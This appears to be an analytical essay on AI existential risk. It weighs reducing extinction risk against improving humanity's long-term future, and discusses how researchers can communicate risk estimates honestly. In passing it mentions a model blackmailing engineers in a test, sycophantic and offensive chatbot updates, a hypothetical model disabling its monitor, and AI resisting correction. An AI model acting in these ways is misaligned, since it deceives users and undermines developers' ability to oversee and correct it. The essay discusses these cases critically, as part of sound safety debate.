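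The low value of F matters as much as the high value of S. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) lists the reasons MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give for thinking F is low. Earlier societies kept slaves and saw little wrong with it, so a future society could also make a terrible moral mistake without noticing, perhaps in how it treats digital minds. It might also leave most of the resources in space unused. And if a future's value depends on many factors multiplied together, ten factors that each reach 90 per cent of their ideal level would give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the ideal value.

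In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best one could still contain far more joy and discovery than all of history so far. Many people would happily settle for that, and they will find the argument convincing only if they agree that a future with a thousand times as many happy people is about a thousand times as good.

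### From scale to marginal value

No researcher can remove all existential risk or perfect the future, so the factor of 36 doesn't show what one more year of work would achieve. In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate on whether to reduce extinction risk or improve the futures in which humanity survives. Its *Discussion Thread: Existential Choices Debate Week* told people to think about where the next talented person or funder with no preference would do the most good, which is the question a researcher faces.

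On MacAskill's figures, one extra percentage point of Flourishing adds 0.8 points to expected value and one extra point of Surviving adds 0.1, so the advantage per point is 8 to 1 rather than 36 to 1. A year of steering is therefore better than a year of safety work if it adds more than an eighth as many points to Flourishing as safety work would add to Surviving. Nobody has a good estimate of how many points a year of either would add.

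The scale of a problem can grow without changing the marginal value of working on it. Suppose philosophers discover that the best feasible future is ten times as good as they had thought, while the future people expect stays the same. F falls from 10 to 1 per cent, and the ratio in MacAskill's example rises from 36 to 396. But a law that slightly improves the future still improves it by the same amount, and preventing extinction still saves the same expected future, so the choice between the two doesn't change.

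MacAskill and Trammell do try to get from scale to marginal value. They guess that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times as neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel. Multiplying these guesses gives Flourishing an advantage of 10 to 1,000 times. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority", and MacAskill says he isn't confident that it comes first. They evidently don't trust their guesses enough to rely on the product, and no one else should rely on it.

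### Will other people do the work?

The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, and MacAskill uses that figure for his trillion-dollar estimate of Americans' desire to survive. Hardly anyone has a similar desire to use distant star systems well, or to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake. So he expects society to spend much more on survival as risks become obvious, but to keep neglecting parts of Flourishing.

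Rohin Shah and David Mathers challenged this in the EA Forum discussion of Forethought's essays. Shah pointed out that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who does not die of something else. MacAskill replied that people are far keener to avoid dying in the next ten years, and that they almost never do things they know have a 5 per cent chance of killing them. Mathers answered that individual caution may not help, because one company that is too optimistic about safety can endanger everybody, and a careful rival gains little by stopping alone.

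Events in 2026 fit Shah's and Mathers's objections better than MacAskill's expectation. The July attack on Hugging Face was at least a small warning shot, but Congress passed no law. People's wish to survive may lead them to act later. Until then, survival is also neglected, and researchers can't safely leave it to the public.

Work on Flourishing still has far fewer people. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) estimates that around ten people aim specifically at a near-best long-term future. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, so he has an interest in the answer, and the number depends on whom he counts. He acknowledges that people who campaign for justice may improve the distant future without aiming at it. Lawyers who defend courts and elections also make a permanent dictatorship less likely. A better test of neglect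 is to count the people working on each task. Thousands of people defend democracy, but very few study how to stop someone from using AI to stage a coup.

### The weakest point

MacAskill thinks that if his case fails, it probably fails on tractability, or how much progress extra work would make. A single company can invest in alignment research, and a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules on outer space or the rights of digital minds need many governments to agree. Some people will resist such rules, because granting rights to digital minds could cost those who profit from them a lot of money. Other problems will arise only after AI has become extremely capable, when AI systems may do most of the research and make early human work irrelevant. A new field also takes years to build, so MacAskill and Trammell think this work looks better if AGI is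 at least three years away.

Their general reason for optimism is that few problems are hopeless. They assume that every doubling of effort brings equal progress. If one doubling solves 10 per cent of an ordinary problem, it solves 1 per cent of a problem ten times as hard. Solving 10 per cent of the harder problem then takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort. They think problems that hard are rare, apart from those that have no solution even in theory or that nobody can think of a plan for solving.

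But that reasoning assumes that work on a problem is at least more likely to help than harm. If an action is about as likely to do harm as good, spending more on it won't help. James Brobin's *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives examples of work that might do harm. People could use AI to help them reflect on morality, then go badly wrong because the AI lacked some moral sense that humans have. Increasing humanity's power could be harmful if humanity went on to spread suffering through space. Ben West made a similar point on the EA Forum about rights for digital minds. Those rights might protect digital minds from abuse, but digital minds could soon outnumber humans so heavily that humans lost control.

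MacAskill and Trammell find the history of AI safety more persuasive. A decade ago, someone who wanted to work on AI takeover had almost nowhere to go except the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and the two of them doubted that anyone could make much progress. Now dozens of organisations employ people to work on AI takeover or engineered pandemics. They expect the same to happen with Flourishing, and suggest starting with small versions of the later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, and AI companies already have to decide which values to give their models.

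A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people are really any safer than they were a decade ago. The question matters because growth in jobs and funding shows that a field can absorb people, but doesn't show that it has reduced the danger. AI safety has had some successes, such as the training that stopped recent Claude models from resorting to blackmail in Anthropic's test. These came once researchers had models to experiment on. Researchers can also experiment on the values of current AI, but not on questions such as who should govern another star system.

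### Could later generations do it instead?

One reason to put survival first is that, if humanity survives, later people will presumably have better technology, more knowledge and perhaps superintelligent advisers, so they could improve the future themselves. MacAskill replies that decisions made this century could become permanent. Dictators have always died, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. People might create digital minds whose values never change. The first settlers of a star system might be able to defend it against everyone who came later.

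How much this matters depends on what later people would do if nothing became permanent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that decisions made soon will lock in a future worth 10 per cent of the best one, and that otherwise later people will reach the best one on their own. F is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.82. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.82 points to expected value, while raising the value of the locked-in future by one point adds only 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Steering would therefore have to raise the value of the locked-in future by more than five points to do as much good as safety work that raises the chance of survival by one.

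So the objection is a dispute about the 10 per cent figure. Anyone who trusts later people to get things right should set F much higher and concentrate on survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with different starting values would agree, even after long reflection with superintelligent help, or would act on conclusions they disliked. Powerful people today rarely consult moral philosophers before making big decisions, which supports their doubt, although superintelligent advisers might be much harder to ignore.

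In Brobin's view, MacAskill argues well that some effects could last but gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether they will be good. A space treaty signed now might be worse than one people write later with the help of superintelligence. MacAskill's proposals partly address this worry. He recommends that countries make explicitly temporary commitments, so that a poor treaty would expire. He also says people should aim for "viatopia" rather than any fixed picture of utopia. Viatopia is his term for a society that has very low existential risk, tolerates many moral views and keeps its options open. His advice makes detailed visions like Foresight's less useful as goals, though they could still inspire people or reveal unforeseen problems.

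### When survival and flourishing are linked

In the formula V = S × F, the two factors seem separate, but whatever makes a world dangerous may also make its future worse. MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing level of 19 per cent, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and a level of 1 per cent. The averages are a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent Flourishing.

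Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This is 19 times as likely to be in the badly run world, so there is a 95 per cent chance that they saved that world. The expected value of the future they saved is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent of the best feasible one. Their work was worth about a fifth of what the average of 10 per cent suggested.

The link could also run the other way, so that dangerous worlds that someone rescues have better futures than average. A commenter in Forethought's EA Forum discussion argued that competition between scientists, companies and countries has done a great deal for human progress but also drives AI risk. A world under one all-powerful authority might be safer but worse to live in. MacAskill replied that competition may be less beneficial in future, because it helped partly by speeding up economic and scientific progress,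 which will matter less once AI has made most of the discoveries. He also said he felt torn about centralisation.

Herd thinks that if researchers solve alignment, people will probably get a near-best future, and that if they don't, everybody will die. On that view F is close to 1, and survival is almost all that matters. Another commenter objected that alignment research may produce an AI that does what its operators want without settling who the operators are or what they should want. Someone could align an AI perfectly with a dictator. Herd thinks that nearly everyone, given enough time to think about it, would want others to flourish, but history gives little reason to expect this of people who hold absolute power.

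### What markets will supply

When a newsletter reader suggested that AI companies are already working towards flourishing, MacAskill replied that it depends on what they are doing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given a fuller answer in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how AI could cure diseases, reduce poverty and improve mental health. He and his company had talked mostly about risks, he wrote, mainly because effort spent on them would make more difference, since market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also feared that a chief executive who praised AI would sound like a propagandist, disliked people who talk like prophets leading others to salvation, and thought science-fiction imagery made it hard to take the subject seriously.

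He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear, and an inspiring future to fight for. Since then he has focused mainly on the dangers again. In April 2025 he called for faster research into how models work internally. *The Adolescence of Technology* was about the risks of powerful AI, including its use to seize power, and his September 2026 essay called for slower development. These choices fit his original reasoning, since investors already have a financial reason to develop profitable medicines.

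Antibiotics show that markets do not supply every useful product. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant, which limits sales. Researchers who want to speed up AI's benefits would therefore do the most good in areas like this, where people need a product but companies can't make much money from it. If they worked on a profitable cancer drug, they would probably replace someone a company would have hired anyway.

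Markets do even less for steering. Future people can't buy anything today, and digital minds own nothing. Protection against a coup benefits every citizen, including those who refuse to pay for it, so companies can't easily sell it. A would-be dictator, however, might pay a lot for an AI that obeys every order. Amodei accepted part of this in 2024. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy and peace unless people worked for them.

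Companies have a commercial reason to give their models good manners and some good values. Few businesses want a chatbot that insults their customers or praises Hitler, as xAI's Grok did in July 2025. But customers also like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it made the model agree with users too readily, and said that training on users' approval ratings may have contributed. An AI that helps people see their moral mistakes could be less popular than one that tells them they are right. So companies will supply some of the character MacAskill wants, but may undersupply the parts that annoy people.

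### Projects that serve both aims

Researchers don't always have to choose between survival and flourishing. *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited EA Forum users to question Moorhouse in April. One user, Rafael, compared society to a ship that will probably miss the tiny island where the best future lies. He thought people should improve the ship so that it reliably moves to better waters. Moorhouse agreed that gambling on a great future could be reckless, for example if it meant giving one ruler all the power and hoping for the best. He hoped that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements would mostly involve the same projects, such as preventing concentrated power.

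Several of the projects that Forethought recommends could reduce existential risk too, though each has a possible cost.

| Project | How it could help civilisation survive | How it could improve the future | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | Keeps outside checks on whoever launches dangerous systems | Leaves many groups with a say | Wider access to powerful AI could help terrorists |
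| Giving AI good values | An AI that escaped control might still treat people well | People would get better advice | An AI with firm but mistaken values might resist correction |
| Building AI that helps people reason | Officials might notice dangers sooner | Society might avoid moral mistakes | The same skills could help an AI mislead people |
| Slowing AI development | Gives alignment researchers more time | Gives institutions more time to prepare | People who die during the delay miss the benefits |

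Work on AI's values has the least certain effect on survival. Many safety researchers want systems that accept correction, because developers will probably make mistakes. MacAskill wants AI to have good values as well, partly so that if it took over, the civilisation it built would still have some value. The two aims can conflict when developers order an AI to do something it considers wrong. Brobin adds that an AI trained to guide people's moral decisions could do great harm if its values were even slightly wrong. Developers could reduce that danger by allowing an AI to refuse an immoral order but not to resist being shut down or retrained.

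Two participants in Moorhouse's discussion thread also disagreed about when to pause AI development. One argued for pausing immediately, to gain time to make AI a competent moral and philosophical adviser. The other preferred an international pause in about two years, when more capable AI could help with such problems and the pause might be ten times as useful. The first replied that AI's philosophical ability may lag behind its other skills, because nobody can quickly check whether a philosophical answer is right. By the later pause, AI might be much better at persuading people but not much better at finding the truth.

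Given that disagreement, either side could usefully measure how well AI reasons about questions that have no answer key. Researchers could start by testing whether a model spots flaws in bad arguments as readily when the user agrees with the conclusion as when the user rejects it. A model that failed this test would be a poor adviser on what to do with the future and an unreliable assistant for alignment research.

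## How should a single researcher divide effort and choose what to say?

Estimates of marginal value can help researchers decide what to work on, but they don't settle what researchers may honestly say. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe can report that figure. She could instead pick a figure for its effect, such as 30 per cent to alarm a complacent audience, or 2 per cent to calm a frightened one and avoid sounding like a crank.

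### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this temptation in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

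For years, critics quoted Schneider's lines about scary scenarios and usually left out the ending. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further and misquoted him in the newspaper of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the error after the issue was printed. In his published reply, Schneider explained that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for all the caveats or all the plausible threats. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he said he meant the lines as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

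Simon treated Schneider unfairly, but the original passage is still poor guidance. In it, Schneider says scientists "have to" leave out doubts, then hopes they will be honest anyway. His reply is more useful. It recommends metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as comparing a danger to loaded dice. It also recommends writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people who hear the short version can look up the caveats. Scientists should separate what can happen and how likely it is, which are scientific questions, from what to do about it, which depends on values. They should also say whether a probability is objective or subjective. Every estimate of existential risk from AI is subjective, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

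### Choosing a topic and shading a probability

Every speaker has to leave things out. A philosopher who writes a whole book about good futures isn't lying about the risk, and neither is an engineer who talks for an hour about how AI systems fail. Each can prevent a misunderstanding by stating their estimate of the danger in one sentence.

Changing the estimate itself is different. Suppose a legislator would support a costly safety law only if the risk of catastrophe were above 7 per cent. Ten experts privately think it is 10 per cent, but each tells her 5 per cent in order to seem moderate. Reassured that ten experts agree, she votes against the law. If they thought the risk was 5 per cent and told her 10, she would vote for a law she would have rejected had she known their real views. In both cases the experts have made a decision that belonged to her. They may also mislead one another,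 because an expert who hears nine colleagues say 5 per cent may start to doubt his own 10.

Presenting facts selectively falls somewhere between the two. A speaker could describe how Claude Opus 4 blackmailed fictional engineers in a test and leave out that later Claude models stopped doing so. Every sentence would be true, but the audience would probably overestimate the risk. A speaker can check for this by asking whether she would mind if someone in the audience read out what she had omitted.

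### Caution can mislead too

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists have more often understated climate change than exaggerated it, although people who worry about honesty in warnings usually worry about exaggeration. They compared what happened with earlier predictions, mainly those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank much faster than the models had predicted. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and suggest that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one because their profession values restraint.

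One cause may be that scientists get into more trouble for false alarms than for missed dangers. In January 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a large ozone hole could open that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, Arctic ozone fell to the lowest level on record. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than what they published.

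The IPCC's 2007 report shows how a group can understate a danger without anyone lying. The report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. The IPCC did not trust its models of how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea, so it left any future acceleration out of these figures. The report disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

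This is decent evidence that large scientific assessments of the climate leaned towards caution, but it covers only a handful of topics, and the first IPCC report predicted more warming than occurred. Restraint is also hard to distinguish from ordinary error, since models can be wrong in one direction for physical reasons. And the finding does not show that AI researchers understate existential risk. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from individuals who chose the subject because it alarmed them, whereas IPCC authors have to agree on a text. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes. Still, the study shows that a low estimate isn't automatically the honest one, and it makes MIRI's complaint that colleagues water down their views in public easier to believe.

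### Advocates and honest brokers

A researcher who reports her estimate faithfully still has to decide whether to recommend a policy. Pielke (2007), in "Making sense of science in policy and politics", the last chapter of *The Honest Broker*, argues that scientists can choose among four roles. A pure scientist stays out of politics. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one. An honest broker sets out the options and sometimes adds new ones, much as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go.

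Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. Someone who announces that research proves AI must stop would be a stealth advocate, because no research can settle how much weight to give the people who will die during a halt. MIRI is an open advocate, since it says it wants a shutdown and explains why. Open advocates can still meet disapproval, however. Schneider told a seminar in 2001, according to Stanford University, that scientists who took positions on policy met more tolerance than they had twenty years earlier, but only up to a point.

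Few researchers qualify as honest brokers, though the role sounds ideal for an AI researcher who sees both the danger and the benefits. According to The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, the broker must have no stake in the outcome. Many people who know most about AI own shares in the companies that build it, and many who study existential risk are paid by donors who already worry about it. Pielke himself thinks a single person can hardly ever act as a broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* also notes that brokers are more often organisations than people. A committee is also more likely to be heard. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a lone scientist's voice in government today is "lost in the din".

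Pielke adds that the right role depends on the situation, and gives the examples of an approaching tornado and a national policy on abortion. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to live, so an expert should tell people to take shelter. People want different things from abortion policy, so an expert should not choose for them. Researchers disagree about which case AI resembles. Yudkowsky thinks it is closer to the tornado. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent, and that AI might save her parents' lives, sees a conflict of values. A researcher should therefore say which case she thinks she is in before telling an audience what to do.

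She should also disclose who pays her, because audiences will ask. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. People who promote AI's benefits face the same suspicion, which is partly why Dario Amodei said so little about those benefits. Disclosure lets an audience allow for a bias, though it doesn't remove it. It helps less with the choice of topic, since a researcher whose grant pays for work on good futures may sincerely come to think they are neglected.

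### How people heard Bostrom

A researcher who warns about AI and also about excessive fear of it can be reported as having changed sides, as Bostrom was after his 2023 conversation with Florence Read. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Bostrom spent the first 80 per cent of the conversation on existential risk and the last 20 per cent on the worry about overshoot. Jordan Chase-Young then posted a transcript of the last part on social media, saying that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", referring to the investor Peter Thiel's name for him. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* said that one of AI's biggest doomsayers had done an about-face, though it reported further down that he thought concern was still too low.

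The 80 per cent figure is roughly right for the order of the conversation, since Read asks about the benefits almost three-quarters of the way through UnHerd's edited text. But much of what comes before is about surveillance, propaganda and the moral status of digital minds rather than AI killing everyone. In Mowshowitz's own notes, Bostrom introduces the alignment problem only after about 20 minutes. The figure is fair if it includes the danger of a permanent surveillance state, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

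The claim that Bostrom regrets his focus on risk has a weaker basis. In the transcript that Chase-Young posted, Read asks, "Do you regret that focus on risk?" and Bostrom begins, "Yeah, because I think, now". He then says that for decades perhaps 10,000 people were building AI while about five were thinking about how to control it, that this has changed, and that there is "less need now maybe" to add to concern. These are reasons why his focus was right at the time and could now shift. Moments later he says there should still be more concern. UnHerd's edited text omits the whole exchange. A transcript can't show whether "yeah" was an answer or a way to start talking, so it's worth listening to the video before relying on it. Mowshowitz took it as regret that Bostrom hadn't mentioned overshoot earlier, and was puzzled because nothing else Bostrom said implied that raising concern had been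 a mistake.

Opponents of caution had an obvious reason to quote the last part, but it was also the newest. People who knew Bostrom's name already knew that he considered AI dangerous, so they learned little from the first half-hour. The Browser's *Nick Things*, a reading list with no evident side in the dispute, also chose a passage from the end, in which he says that he would like AI to arrive before a revolution in biotechnology. The same thing has kept happening to him. Futurism ran the headline *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025), and eight months later it presented him as the man who thinks extinction is a risk we have to take. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) said he was now going in the opposite direction. Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années* took its headline from his hopes, although he says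 in the interview that alignment is far from solved and the risk is still considerable.

Anyone who wants to say both things should therefore expect other people to separate them and repeat the less familiar half. The best protection is to put both in one short sentence, such as "I think we should worry more than we do, and I'd still oppose a permanent ban." A journalist who quotes only half of that sentence has to leave a visible gap. If an interviewer offers a dramatic summary of the speaker's life, the speaker should correct it before explaining anything. Bostrom could have answered "No, the warnings were needed, but I'd put my next hour elsewhere." He again began with "Yeah" when Read suggested that the doomerist work was done.

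Researchers can also make their advice harder to distort by naming a policy, such as "test models before release, and don't ban medical AI." Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented at the time that society would probably overreact and underreact at once, taking drastic steps that achieve little while neglecting simple ones that would help. If he is right, simply urging more concern or less concern is poor advice.

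Bostrom could instead have kept quiet about overshoot, so that nobody could use his remarks to argue against caution. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought Bostrom was wrong about the balance of risks, and considered underreaction far more likely and more harmful. But Bensinger was "extremely glad" that people worried about AI say such things aloud, because a movement that can discuss its own possible mistakes can change course. Bostrom's silence would also have left people who asked him about the future with an incomplete answer, since he believed that overshoot had become more likely.

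### Sharing out the work

Once a researcher has decided to be honest, she can ask where her time does the most good. A whole field should move effort from activities where an extra hour does little good to those where it does more, until an extra hour does equal good in each.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a field has 100 researchers. When n of them do a given kind of work, one more researcher adds about k/n units of good, where k is 2 for warnings, 5 for alignment research and 3 for beneficial work.

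| Work | People now | Good one more would do | Best number of people | Good one more would then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 50 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Alignment research | 40 | 0.125 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Beneficial work | 10 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.10 |

Thirty people should stop writing warnings, and most of them should move to beneficial work. Twenty others should keep writing warnings, and alignment research should still have the most people. Beneficial work is more valuable at the margin only until 20 people have moved. The rule also assumes that each extra person adds less than the one before, which is false for warnings when a government acts only above some threshold of concern.

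The Future of Humanity Institute used a rougher version of the rule. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's account of its method, which was to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract bright people, and move on once the field could survive without the institute. In the early 2010s the institute largely wound down its research on human enhancement as Bostrom and others turned to AI. Bostrom's later move from AI's dangers to life in a solved world fits the same pattern. This approach suits people who are good at starting things, but it would be disastrous if everybody followed it, because somebody has to stay and do the next twenty years of work.

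Individual researchers shouldn't copy the field's overall division of effort, partly because they differ in what they do well. Imagine a former government adviser who could persuade ten officials in a year or write one good alignment paper, and a mathematician who could persuade two officials or write one paper. If each spends half the year on each task, together they persuade six officials and write one paper. If each specialises, they persuade ten and still write one paper. Most researchers should therefore spend most of their time on whatever they do unusually well. A little mixing still makes sense, because people who do research have more to say in public, and someone who only does research may not learn what officials need to know.

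### When everyone reacts to the same news

In the example, each of the 50 people who write warnings can see that beneficial work would be more useful. If all 50 reason alike and switch, beneficial work has 60 people instead of 30, and one more there adds only 0.05. Nobody is left to warn about even a new danger. Each person made a sensible choice given what the others were doing at the time, but their combined moves made the figures they relied on out of date. If they noticed the mistake and rushed back, the field could swing back and forth for years, because learning a new specialism takes years.

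They could avoid this with a lottery. If each of the 50 has a 40 per cent chance of moving to beneficial work and a 20 per cent chance of moving to alignment, about 20 will stay, which is the right number. The actual number would almost always be between 13 and 27. An even better method would be for those with the least talent for public writing to move first, but people would have to tell one another their plans. Funders can help by publishing how many people work on each problem and by paying for a few moves at a time.

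A shared signal can also be wrong. If 50 people all follow one interview with Bostrom, they will all repeat his mistakes, and he has said that he feels very much in the dark. Some of their mistakes would cancel out if they each studied the evidence and decided for themselves. MIRI changed course in the opposite direction in 2024, putting more effort into warnings. This did some good even if MIRI was mistaken, because it kept the field from leaning entirely one way.

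### A philosopher with few readers

A philosopher might have a few hundred readers, nearly all colleagues who already know the argument about superintelligence well. Another general warning from him would change almost nobody's mind. He should choose a neglected question that needs his training, such as when an AI company should treat a model's refusal as a moral objection rather than a malfunction, and send his answer to the few people who write the rules for such cases. He could still teach a class on existential risk each year, since people who know little about the subject are the most likely to learn from him.

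The researcher should return to warning if he can reach someone important who has never heard a serious case for worrying about AI. For example, a former student might now advise the minister drafting a law on AI, and one afternoon with her could matter more than his next three papers.

His main conflict of interest is that he would enjoy the philosophical question even if it were useless. Universities reward him for original ideas, so he has a motive to believe the world needs them. Before starting, he should try to name one person who would act differently because of his answer. If he can't, he should pick another question.

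### An employee with new evidence

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that its newest model, due for release in a month, sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. Almost nobody else knows this, so telling the right people is far more useful than anything else she could do that week. She should write down exactly what she saw, including how many times she ran the test, and take it at once to people inside the company who can delay the release. If they ignore her, she should get independent legal advice and go to a regulator or outside evaluator. She should speak publicly only if those routes fail, and leave out details that would help someone misuse the model.

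The order matters partly for her own protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, but it does not give the same protection to those who go straight to a newspaper. Careful wording also protects her credibility. Others can check a claim like "The model disabled its monitor in 3 of 200 runs," whereas "AI is about to escape" goes far beyond what she found.

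The advice would change if the company had already confirmed the failure, stopped the release and told outside evaluators. Everyone who could act on her warning would then already know about the failure, and she would do more good by helping to repair the model. But if colleagues saw the same failure, she shouldn't assume that one of them has reported it. Each may be waiting for another to do it, which is just as bad as everyone rushing to do the same thing.

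She has strong financial reasons to stay silent, since a delayed release could cut the value of her shares. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms only after journalists reported them. But she could also have reasons to exaggerate, such as a grudge or a job offer from a rival. Asking a colleague with no such motive to repeat the test would help with both problems. If she goes public, she should say what she owns and where she plans to work next.

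### A famous scientist

The last case is a scientist who has won every prize in her field and has said in hundreds of interviews that AI could end civilisation. Another interview like these would tell her audience nothing new. She should use her fame for things only a famous person can do. She could ask a committee chair to hold a vote on a particular testing law, explain what a new incident does and doesn't show, or take a younger researcher with better evidence to a meeting he couldn't have arranged himself. She could also turn down her next television invitation and suggest him instead.

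She should go back to repeating herself if a close vote were approaching and several undecided legislators wrongly thought she had changed her mind. Headlines like the ones about Bostrom make that mistake quite possible, and those legislators, who could decide the vote, would then learn something new from a plain statement that she is as worried as ever.

The researcher's reputation gives her a conflict of interest. Broadcasters invite her because her warnings are frightening, and she would look foolish if the danger turned out to be small. A seat on an AI company's board would bias her the other way. One remedy is to publish her estimate of the risk on the same date every year, giving her reasons and disclosing any payments from the industry, so that changing her mind becomes routine. If her estimate fell from 50 to 20 per cent, her allies might urge her to keep it to herself. She should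 publish it anyway, and say in the same sentence that 20 per cent is still a terrible risk.
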